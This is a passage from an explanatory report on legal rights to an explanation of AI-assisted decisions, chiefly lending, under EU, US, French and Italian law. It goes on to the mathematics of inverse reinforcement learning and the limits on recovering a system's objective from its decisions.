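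When a human takes the final decision, the explanation has to cover more than the software. Suppose the system estimated Ms K's risk at 20 per cent and recommended refusal for that reason, and the officer agreed partly because her employer was about to close. The explanation would have to cover both the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which include the closure. An objective recovered from the system's recommendations would explain only part of the decision, because no analysis of the system could reveal the closure.

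Article 86 does not specify whether the main elements include an objective. Article 3(1) refers to objectives and Annex IV to what a system optimises for, but Article 86 uses neither expression. A lender could argue that the drafters meant to reserve this information for the authorities. This argument is weakened because Article 86 doesn't mention input data, thresholds or counterfactuals either. It describes what the explanation must be about and leaves the content open. Since Ms K's refusal depended on both her estimated risk and the level of risk the lender would accept, she could reasonably argue that the threshold, at least, was a main element. It is harder to argue that she also needs the figure of 4,500 euros from which the lender derived it.

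The requirement that an explanation be "clear and meaningful" also limits what a deployer can send. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might assume that saving even more would also work, and that the advice would still hold two years later. With a complex model, either assumption could be wrong, so a statement that is clear and correct about the model could still mislead her. The paper proposes that companies attach a card stating which conclusions the recipient can safely draw.

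Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), published in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, criticises the provision as structurally weak on enforceability and accountability.

### When Article 86 gives way to the GDPR

Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (April 2024) pointed out that Article 86 might add little if the GDPR already gave people this right. The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since confirmed that the GDPR does so for automated decisions, so Article 86 now adds less.

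How much it adds depends on how the lender reached its decision.

| How the lender decides | Explanation under the GDPR | What is left for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses Ms K automatically | The lender owes one | Little or nothing |
| A loan officer relies heavily on a score from a credit agency | The agency owes one for the score | Probably the lender's own decision |
| A loan officer genuinely reviews the recommendation of the lender's own system | Usually none under the rules on automated decisions | The whole explanation, if the other conditions apply |

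The second case is the least certain. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Ms K could ask the agency about her score, but the agency's explanation would not cover everything the lender decided. Article 86 gives her a right against the lender as deployer, and the words "only to the extent" in Article 86(3) support treating the two explanations as complementary.

Article 86 is therefore most useful when a human makes the final decision with substantial help from AI. This matters because most decision tools produce recommendations rather than final decisions, as Tajouri and colleagues observed.

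Article 86(2) also allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with it. Article 2(7), which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), preserves data protection law, including the GDPR, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data. A lender could not use the Act's narrower wording to avoid its duties under Article 15 of the GDPR.

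### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act alongside the GDPR changes in the Digital Omnibus. Legislators separated the AI part and passed it first because the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, except for one provision on guidelines. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. For the uses in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. In recital 40, the legislators say they postponed the rules because technical standards and the setting up of national authorities were delayed. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the disclosure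 duties in Article 50 remained on schedule, although providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation neither changes it nor lists it among the postponed provisions. On one reading, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The online edition artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 86 and December 2027 for Articles 13 and 26. Two law firm articles also support this reading, though neither mentions Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that other obligations keep their dates unless the amendments specifically address them.

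The other reading relies on the words "high-risk AI system" in Article 86. Article 6, in the postponed Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, arguably no system has that legal status, so Article 86 is in force but covers no systems. Although Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can already read that list, the list alone does not determine which systems are high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. It would be odd to give people a right that depends on a classification while suspending the rules for making it. If Article 86 applied now, the deployer would also have to explain the decision without the instructions that Article 13 will eventually require the provider to supply.

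Article 111(2) strengthens the second reading. If high-risk systems are already on the market or in service when the relevant part of Chapter III begins to apply, the Act will apply to their operators only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Act defines "operator" to include deployers, and Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation rather than just Chapter III. Taken literally, it would exempt a lender from Article 86, as well as from the postponed duties, for any system introduced before 2 December 2027 and not significantly redesigned afterwards.

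That exemption could last for years. Under recital 39, if a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether changing W alone would count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

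The second reading seems stronger, although only the Court of Justice can settle it. If that reading is right, an applicant whom a loan officer turns down today on an AI system's recommendation cannot yet rely on Article 86. She may not be able to rely on it after December 2027 either, if the lender keeps using the system without significant changes.

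## Rules for credit, platform work and public administration

The GDPR and the AI Act apply across many sectors, so their wording on explanations is general. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) argued that organisations use AI in too many ways for one set of rules to fit them all, and suggested rules for particular sectors. Some sector-specific rules already exist. US credit law requires facts about the applicant, EU platform work rules require information on how much each factor counts, and Italy's highest administrative court has asked for an algorithm's priorities to be disclosed.

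"Weighting" in a law can refer to weights on inputs or weights on outcomes. The lender's system adds five percentage points to Ms K's estimated risk for every late payment, which is a weight on an input. The 4,500 euros that the lender assigns to a default is a weight on an outcome, and only the outcome weight is part of the objective.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires creditors to give reasons for "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. This duty applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes the detailed rules in Regulation B, along with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor has 30 days from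 a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" and must describe the "factors actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the official comments advise that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

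If Ms K had applied to a US lender with the same system, her notice could consist of two phrases, "late payments" and "length of employment". The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the regulation's example, the lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Ms K might therefore learn that her time in the job counted against her, but not that two years was too short.

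Under Regulation B, a creditor also cannot explain its decision just by saying that it relied on its "internal standards or policies", or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling Ms K that her 20 per cent risk exceeded a limit of 13.3 per cent would be close to telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "We count a default as 4,500 euros" looks like a statement of internal policy. The lender could add either sentence to the notice, but it would still have to name the late payments and the job.

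The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages for Ms K's lender were as follows.

| Comparison group | Average late payments | Average years in job | Ms K's extra risk from late payments | Ms K's extra risk from her job |
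|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 1 | 5 | 5 points | 3 points |
| All applicants | 0.8 | 10 | 6 points | 8 points |

Her late payments are the main reason under one comparison, and her short time in the job is the main reason under the other. The lender would probably name both if they were the only two factors, but with hundreds of factors, the choice of comparison could determine which four reasons an applicant sees. The lender's W never appears in the notice, but it indirectly affects the reasons given because it sets the pass mark and so determines who only just passed.

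When a loan officer is involved, the lender must give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the score put Ms K in a grey area and the officer then refused her, the lender would have to give reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty for anyone who uses a credit score and takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report. The Act's notice rules cover employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The person affected must receive the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The Act, as quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), requires the factors to be listed "in the order of their importance". This order roughly indicates their relative weight but gives no figures. The factors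 also explain the score rather than the refusal, so a lender that has disclosed them must still give its own reasons under ECOA.

### What remains of the circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB twice explained how these duties apply to machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that creditors must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to yield any, and that a creditor's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. A note in the circular adds that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for some models. An objective inferred from a lender's decisions is also an approximation made after the fact, so the same reasoning would apply to it.

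Under the CFPB's 2023 circular, a creditor could not tick the nearest reason for refusal on the bureau's sample forms if its real reason was not listed. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, and the creditor writes "insufficient projected income". That would probably be unlawful, even if the creditor believed her profession was relevant because it indicated her future income. The CFPB wanted creditors to state the fact the system used, rather than their view of why it was relevant. This counts against explaining a refusal by its aim, at least in US credit law. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

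The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The formal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), also covered many other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 and finds no criticism of any particular interpretation in the notice. The CFPB said it objected to guidance in general, which it now wants to issue only where it reduces the burden on companies. NCLC advises lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in keeping the circulars useful, but it is right that the withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments unchanged. The circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own.

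Much of their content therefore remains in the regulation. The reasons must still be specific and accurate, and an official comment on the sample forms still forbids ticking the closest factor. Regulation B has no exemption for complex models, so the conclusion of the 2022 circular follows from the text even though the CFPB no longer endorses it. The note on validating approximations and the example about professions have weaker legal support. A court may find them persuasive, but the CFPB no longer tells lenders that it reads the law this way.

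The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, in effect since 21 July 2026:

- They eliminate the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results.
- They narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- They restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

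None of these changes alters the duty to give reasons, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* keeps the same wording on principal reasons. The end of the effects test still matters because the test was one of the few parts of US credit law that made a lender account for its aims. Under it, a lender whose rule disproportionately excluded a protected group could defend the rule by showing a legitimate business need. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

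### State rules in Colorado and California

Colorado will soon require more than the principal reasons. From 1 January 2027, the state's amended AI law will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let people correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to those two activities. Ms K would see every input instead of the two or three that counted most against her, but these would still be facts about her.

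California's privacy regulator adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. Under the rules as adopted, businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Before using the technology, the business must tell people the specific purpose it will be used for. On request, it must explain "the logic" so that the person can understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce an output about them. This explanation may include the parameters behind the output but does not have to. The business must also explain how it used the output to reach its decision.

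The word "purpose", like the AI Act's "intended purpose", refers only to the use of the technology, so it does not cover an objective. The duty to explain how the business used the output is more promising, because a lender could hardly do this without mentioning its cut-off. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Many loan applications will therefore fall outside the rules, and job applicants may benefit more than borrowers.

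### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaced the consumer credit directive of 2008. When a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", Article 18(8) lets the consumer ask the creditor for "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness". The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

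Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that "involves" is a much easier condition to meet than the GDPR's "based solely on". Ms K would have this right even if a loan officer had genuinely reviewed the system's recommendation. Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. That seems right for loans the directive covers, but the directive generally excludes mortgages and loans above 100,000 euros.

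The directive requires the creditor to explain its assessment, which in the example is mainly the 20 per cent estimate and the facts behind it. The lender's W is not part of that assessment. But the creditor must also explain how the processing affected the decision, and it is hard to explain how an estimate of 20 per cent led to a refusal without giving the 13.3 per cent threshold. So the directive probably covers the threshold, but it is less clear that it covers W.

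Górski observes that the directive does not settle what "logic" means. It could require anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulae. Górski uses the GDPR as a guide because its wording is similar, and the obvious starting point is the Court of Justice's reading of "logic" as "procedure and principles". Górski would go further and require a justification consisting of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument linking them. Ms K's lender would then have to defend its threshold, which would involve discussing its aims. Giving only the figure of 4,500 euros would not be enough, because Górski considers numerical weights useless to consumers. The directive's text does not clearly require such a justification.

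The rules have applied since 20 November 2026 (Χαλδούπης, *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια*, 2026). They come from a directive, so each member state has to write them into national law. Austria set the same date for its new law, which also covers interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" (KSV1870, *Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026*, 2026). Other countries were late, and on 1 October the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states two months to transpose the directive (Jornal Económico, *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros*, 2026). Where a state has not yet done so, a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender.

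### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who find work through apps, whether or not they are employees. It contains two duties to explain, one about the system and one about individual decisions.

Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems it uses to monitor them or make decisions about them. National authorities can request the same information. For decision-making systems, the platform must disclose the "main parameters" and "the relative importance of those main parameters", and describe how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions. These duties apply whether or not a worker has received a bad decision.

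How close this comes to an objective depends on how the platform built its system. Suppose a delivery app gives each order to the courier with the best score, which is weighted 70 per cent on expected delivery time and 30 per cent on cost to the platform. The platform wants speed and low cost, so listing the parameters and their relative importance would practically state the objective. Now suppose the app uses machine learning to predict which couriers will be "reliable", relying mostly on their acceptance rates and past punctuality. The platform could comply by listing those two parameters and their relative importance, without revealing what it had counted as reliable when it trained the system.

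That definition can matter more than the parameters. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer employees live further from work and traffic delays them more often, a system that selects for punctuality will disadvantage them.

Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any individual decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. A human has to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, so the written reasons for those decisions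 must account for that person's judgement as well as the software's output.

"Reasons" in Article 11 could mean facts, the platform's rules or its aims. A suspended courier would at least expect to learn what she had done. She would not learn that from "The system maximises on-time deliveries", although knowing it might help her argue that a late delivery caused by a road closure should not count.

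Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive. As with consumer credit, workers in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on these rights against a private platform until national law implements them.

### Public bodies in France and Italy

France has required public bodies to explain algorithmic decisions since 2017. The rules are in its code on relations between the public and the administration, and they apply to any individual decision taken "on the basis of algorithmic processing". The decision does not have to be fully automated. The body must state on the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks, it must then disclose four things in an intelligible form, subject to secrets that the law protects:

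- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, "leur pondération" (their weighting), as applied to the person's situation
- the operations the algorithm carried out

A town might allocate nursery places by points, with 40 points if both parents work and 20 if the child has a sibling at the nursery. These points are weights on inputs, but officials chose them to express the town's priorities. A parent who sees them can tell that the town puts helping working parents ahead of keeping siblings together. The weights in a model trained to detect benefit fraud reveal much less about policy, because they mostly reflect patterns in past cases. The French duty therefore comes closest to disclosing an objective when people wrote the scoring rule themselves.

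In 2018, France's Constitutional Council set further limits on fully automated decisions. The body responsible must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail, how it was applied to them. It also cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. A public body that could only infer its system's objective would struggle to show that it understood and controlled the system well enough.

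The Italian case law began with a national recruitment plan that used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers who ranked high enough to expect better were sent far from home to jobs they had not asked for, and nobody could tell them why. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found that the process breached the principles of impartiality, publicity and transparency. It held that people must be able to know every aspect of such an algorithm, including its authors, how it was developed, the data selected as relevant, and "le priorità assegnate" (the priorities assigned) in the evaluation and decision.

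"Priorities" is the term in these laws that comes closest to an objective. In the teachers' case, it could include whether the algorithm filled unpopular posts before it considered anyone's preferences. The court also said that the body has to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. But the court was thinking of an algorithm that carried out rules people had written, with priorities someone had assigned, and did not consider a system that had learned its priorities from data.

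The Council of State confirmed its approach in December 2019, in ruling 8472 and two related decisions. It added that a software supplier cannot rely on confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires. This is stricter than the GDPR, under which an authority or court weighs a trade secret against the person's interest. Italy's 2023 public procurement code includes a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Its 2025 law on AI requires public bodies to ensure that the people concerned can find out how the AI those bodies use works.

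### The rules compared

None of these rules uses the word "objective" to describe what the person must receive. The table orders them roughly from those that require only facts to the one that requires priorities.

| Rule | Trigger | Who explains | What they must disclose | Inputs, weights or aims | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Adverse action on credit | Creditor | "Specific" and "principal" reasons | Inputs | In force; both circulars withdrawn |
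| Colorado's AI law | AI used to refuse a loan or account | Bank | All the data the AI used | Inputs | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| FCRA | Adverse action using a consumer report and a credit score | User of the score | Score and up to four or five "key factors" | Inputs, in order of importance | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing involved in assessing creditworthiness | Creditor | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Inputs and probably the threshold; aims unclear | Applies since 20 November 2026; some national laws late |
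| California's rules | Technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Business | Specific purpose, logic, and use of the output | Inputs; weights optional; purpose only in general terms | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Use of automated systems | Platform | "Main parameters" and their "relative importance" | Weights, which sometimes reveal aims | Transposition deadline passed on 2 December 2026 |
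| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that a system took or supported | Platform | Explanation; written reasons for serious decisions | Open | Same |
| French administrative code | Individual decision based on an algorithm | Public body | Data, parameters, weighting and operations | Inputs and weights, which sometimes reveal aims | In force |
| Italian Council of State rulings | Algorithm used in an administrative decision | Public body | All aspects, including "priorities" | Inputs and priorities, which come closest to aims | Case law, reinforced by laws of 2023 and 2025 |

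## Recovering an objective from behaviour, and how far it can be known

Several of these rules cover weights or priorities that a company may not have on file, because it bought the system from a vendor or trained it without choosing them explicitly. An analyst can then try to infer the objective from the system's decisions. The two decisions about Ms K and Mr L start to narrow down W, the weight in euros that the lender's system puts on a default.

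### A range for W

Assume for now that the analyst knows each applicant's chance of default, p, and knows that the lender earns 600 euros on a loan. The analyst also knows that the system refuses a loan when W × p exceeds 600, but does not know the value of W.

The system refused Ms K, whose p is 0.20, so W × 0.20 must be more than 600, which means W must be more than 3,000. It approved Mr L, whose p is 0.10, so W can be at most 6,000. The true figure of 4,500 lies in this range, but so do thousands of others. Ms K, who knows only her own result, could work out the lower limit but not the upper one.

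More applicants would narrow the range. The system would refuse someone with one late payment and three years in the job (p = 0.14), which puts W above 4,286. It would approve someone with one late payment and four years in the job (p = 0.13), which puts W at 4,615 or less. If the lender counts only whole payments and whole years, nobody's risk can fall between 13 and 14 per cent, so even a record of every possible application would leave W uncertain by about 330 euros.

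An analyst who needs a single figure has to choose one from the range. One option is to pick the W that makes the observed decisions look clearly better than the alternatives. With only Ms K and Mr L to go on, a W of 4,000 would mean that the lender was 200 euros better off refusing her and 200 euros better off approving him, and no other W makes the smaller of the two margins larger. Maximising the sum of the two margins instead would give a W of 6,000. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by 2,000 euros.

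The range also depends on what the analyst assumes. The two decisions establish only that the system weights a default at 5 to 10 times the earnings from a loan, so an analyst who doesn't know the earnings can't put W in euros. The calculation also treats a refusal as worth 0. If each refusal cost the lender 100 euros in lost future business, the same cut-off of 13.3 per cent would imply a W of 5,250 euros.

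Economists often fix the value of one option in this way so that they can calculate the others. Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still recover incorrect rewards.

### Decisions that unfold over time

The problem gets harder when one decision affects the next. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such cases by describing the system's situation as a Markov decision process. The system still takes an action, a, in a state, s, and receives a reward, r(s, a), but the state can now include whether the customer is new or returning. Two further parts link one decision to the next:

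- The transition probability, T(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state will be s′ if the system takes action a in state s.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, then 100 euros next year count as 90 euros now.

An optimal policy makes the expected total of all these rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose Ms K's lender also offers small starter loans, on which it loses 50 euros on average. Half of the borrowers return a year later for a larger loan, which earns the lender 300 euros on average. With a γ of 0.9, a starter loan is worth −50 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 300, or 85 euros. The lender therefore makes these loans even though they lose money at first.

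The general version of this calculation is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best available action plus the discounted average value of the states it could lead to. The symbol Σ means the sum over all possible next states.

Reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and looks for the best policy, and the inverse method starts with the policy and looks for the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for the case where rewards depend only on the state. If we call the action that the system takes in each state action 1, then for every other action a:

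(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and the alternative, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the system carries on as observed. Multiplying it by (P₁ − Pₐ) gives the difference in expected long-run value between the states the two actions lead to. The condition therefore means that switching to another action would not, on average, lead to a better outcome from any state.

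Most real problems have too many states to list a reward for each one. Analysts instead choose some features of a state and look for a weight for each:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ measures a feature, and each α is its weight. The lender's objective has two features, repayment with a weight of 600 and default with a weight of −3,900. Limiting the objective to a list of features makes the problem manageable, but the analyst can only find weights for features on the list. If the system also favours customers who might buy insurance, and insurance is not on the list, the method will attribute the effect to something else.

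### Behaviour that is only roughly optimal

Ng and Russell's condition requires every observed action to be the best one available. People and many systems are less consistent than that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the condition with a model in which behaviour becomes more likely as its reward rises:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

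A path is a sequence of states and actions, such as a taxi driver's route. f(path) counts the features along it, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ contains a weight for each feature. The path's reward is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight. Z makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route whose reward is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

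The name comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the average features of the drivers' routes. The model uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

The algorithm finds the weights by trial and correction. It starts with a guess, predicts which routes drivers would take with those weights, and compares the features of the predicted routes with those of the real ones. If real drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways and tries again. It stops when the average features of the predicted and real routes match.

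For a single decision, the same idea gives a formula for the chance of approval:

P(approve) = exp(A / σ) / (exp(A / σ) + exp(B / σ))

A is the value of approving, B is the value of refusing, and σ sets how erratic the decisions are. Suppose the lender's decisions followed this formula with a σ of 100 euros. Approving Ms K is worth −300 euros on average, so applicants like her would get a loan about 5 per cent of the time. Approving Mr L is worth 150 euros, so applicants like him would get one about 82 per cent of the time. An analyst who measured both rates precisely would have two equations and two unknowns, and could solve for W, getting exactly 4,500.

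An analyst can therefore learn more about the objective of an erratic lender than of a consistent one, because how often the lender makes each choice shows how close the decision was. But lending software normally gives the same answer to the same application. Its decisions would look random only if it used information that the analyst couldn't see. Rawat and Rust note that economists interpret the formula this way, as the result of consistent choices based on partly hidden information.

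### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a complete description of a policy is consistent with many objectives. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good and any behaviour optimal. Setting R to zero satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. In the maximum-entropy model, a zero reward would make all options equally likely, so it no longer fits every policy.

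Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes neither the optimal behaviour nor the order of preference among outcomes.

A third change, called potential-based shaping, can make the objective look very different. The analyst gives each state s an arbitrary number, Φ(s), and calculates a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

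The new reward adds the discounted average Φ of the states an action leads to and subtracts the Φ of the state in which the action was taken. Over time these additions and subtractions cancel out, so the same actions remain optimal. If the analyst sets Φ to 300 for a returning customer and to 0 for everyone else, two objectives could explain the starter loans.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
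|---|---|---|
| Make a starter loan | −50 | 85 |
| Refuse a starter loan | 0 | 0 |
| Make the larger loan to a returning customer | 300 | 0 |
| Refuse the larger loan | 0 | −300 |

A lender with either set of rewards would make both kinds of loan. Under the original rewards, starter loans are a way to attract profitable customers, whereas under the shaped rewards they are valuable in themselves and the larger loans earn nothing. A customer or regulator would draw quite different conclusions from these two descriptions, and no one could tell which was right from any record of the lender's decisions under the same conditions.

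Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much ambiguity is left under the maximum-entropy model. They proved that the analyst can choose any value for each state and still find exactly one reward function that fits the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a | s) is how often the system takes action a in state s, v(s) is the value the analyst chose for the state, and λ corresponds to σ above. With 100 states and two actions, there are 200 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 100 independent numbers, because the chance of refusal in each state is one minus the chance of approval, so behaviour leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

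Recent work has refined this result without removing the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a similar formula and uses assumptions about the reward's structure, such as sparsity, to narrow the set of possible rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to more general kinds of states and actions. It finds that behaviour determines rewards only up to shaping and up to changes in situations the agent never reaches. For example, if a lender has never had an applicant over 80, its record can't show how it would weigh a default by one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method. Better algorithms or more data of the same kind will therefore not remove it.

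### Aims and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the system's estimate of each applicant's risk. But an outside analyst sees only the late payments, the years in the job and the result.

If the system internally estimated Ms K's risk at 0.25 instead of 0.20, a W of 2,500 would explain both decisions. It would give 2,500 × 0.25 = 625 for Ms K, which is above 600 and leads to refusal, and 2,500 × 0.10 = 250 for Mr L, which is below 600 and leads to approval. This W lies outside the range of 3,000 to 6,000, which was correct only if the analyst had the right p.

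More decisions might rule out this rival, but they can't rule out every rival. Another system could overstate everyone's risk by 80 per cent and have a W of 2,500. It would put Ms K's risk at 0.36 and Mr L's at 0.18. Since 1.8 × 2,500 is 4,500, W × p would be the same as before for every applicant, and so would every decision. The original system estimates risk accurately and gives defaults a high weight, while this one gives them a lower weight but overestimates risk. Ms K might want to challenge the weight in the original system and the estimate of her risk in this one.

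In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. They proved the much more general result that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The lender's record is therefore compatible even with a system that aims to lose as much money as possible and always picks the wrong action for that aim.

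Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an analyst can't rule out the last explanation by preferring simple ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the money-losing lender is about as simple as the ordinary one. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else.

People still manage to judge each other's aims, often with similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An analyst might reasonably assume that a lender would rather make money than lose it. That assumption rules out the lender that wants to lose money, but it does not help the analyst choose between a W of 4,500 and a W of 2,500 with inflated risks.

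To separate beliefs from aims, the analyst has to make an assumption about one of them. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst with repayment records could assume the same about the lender, but if the system overstated risk, this would wrongly attribute its pessimism to W. Where the aim is obvious, the analyst can instead assume the aim and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers wanted to win the game, and could then infer what they believed about their chances with different serves.

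### When the analyst's model is wrong

Every method for recovering a reward from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors in this model from ambiguity about the reward. A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards fit the same policy under a given model. The model is misspecified if the agent doesn't behave as the model assumes.

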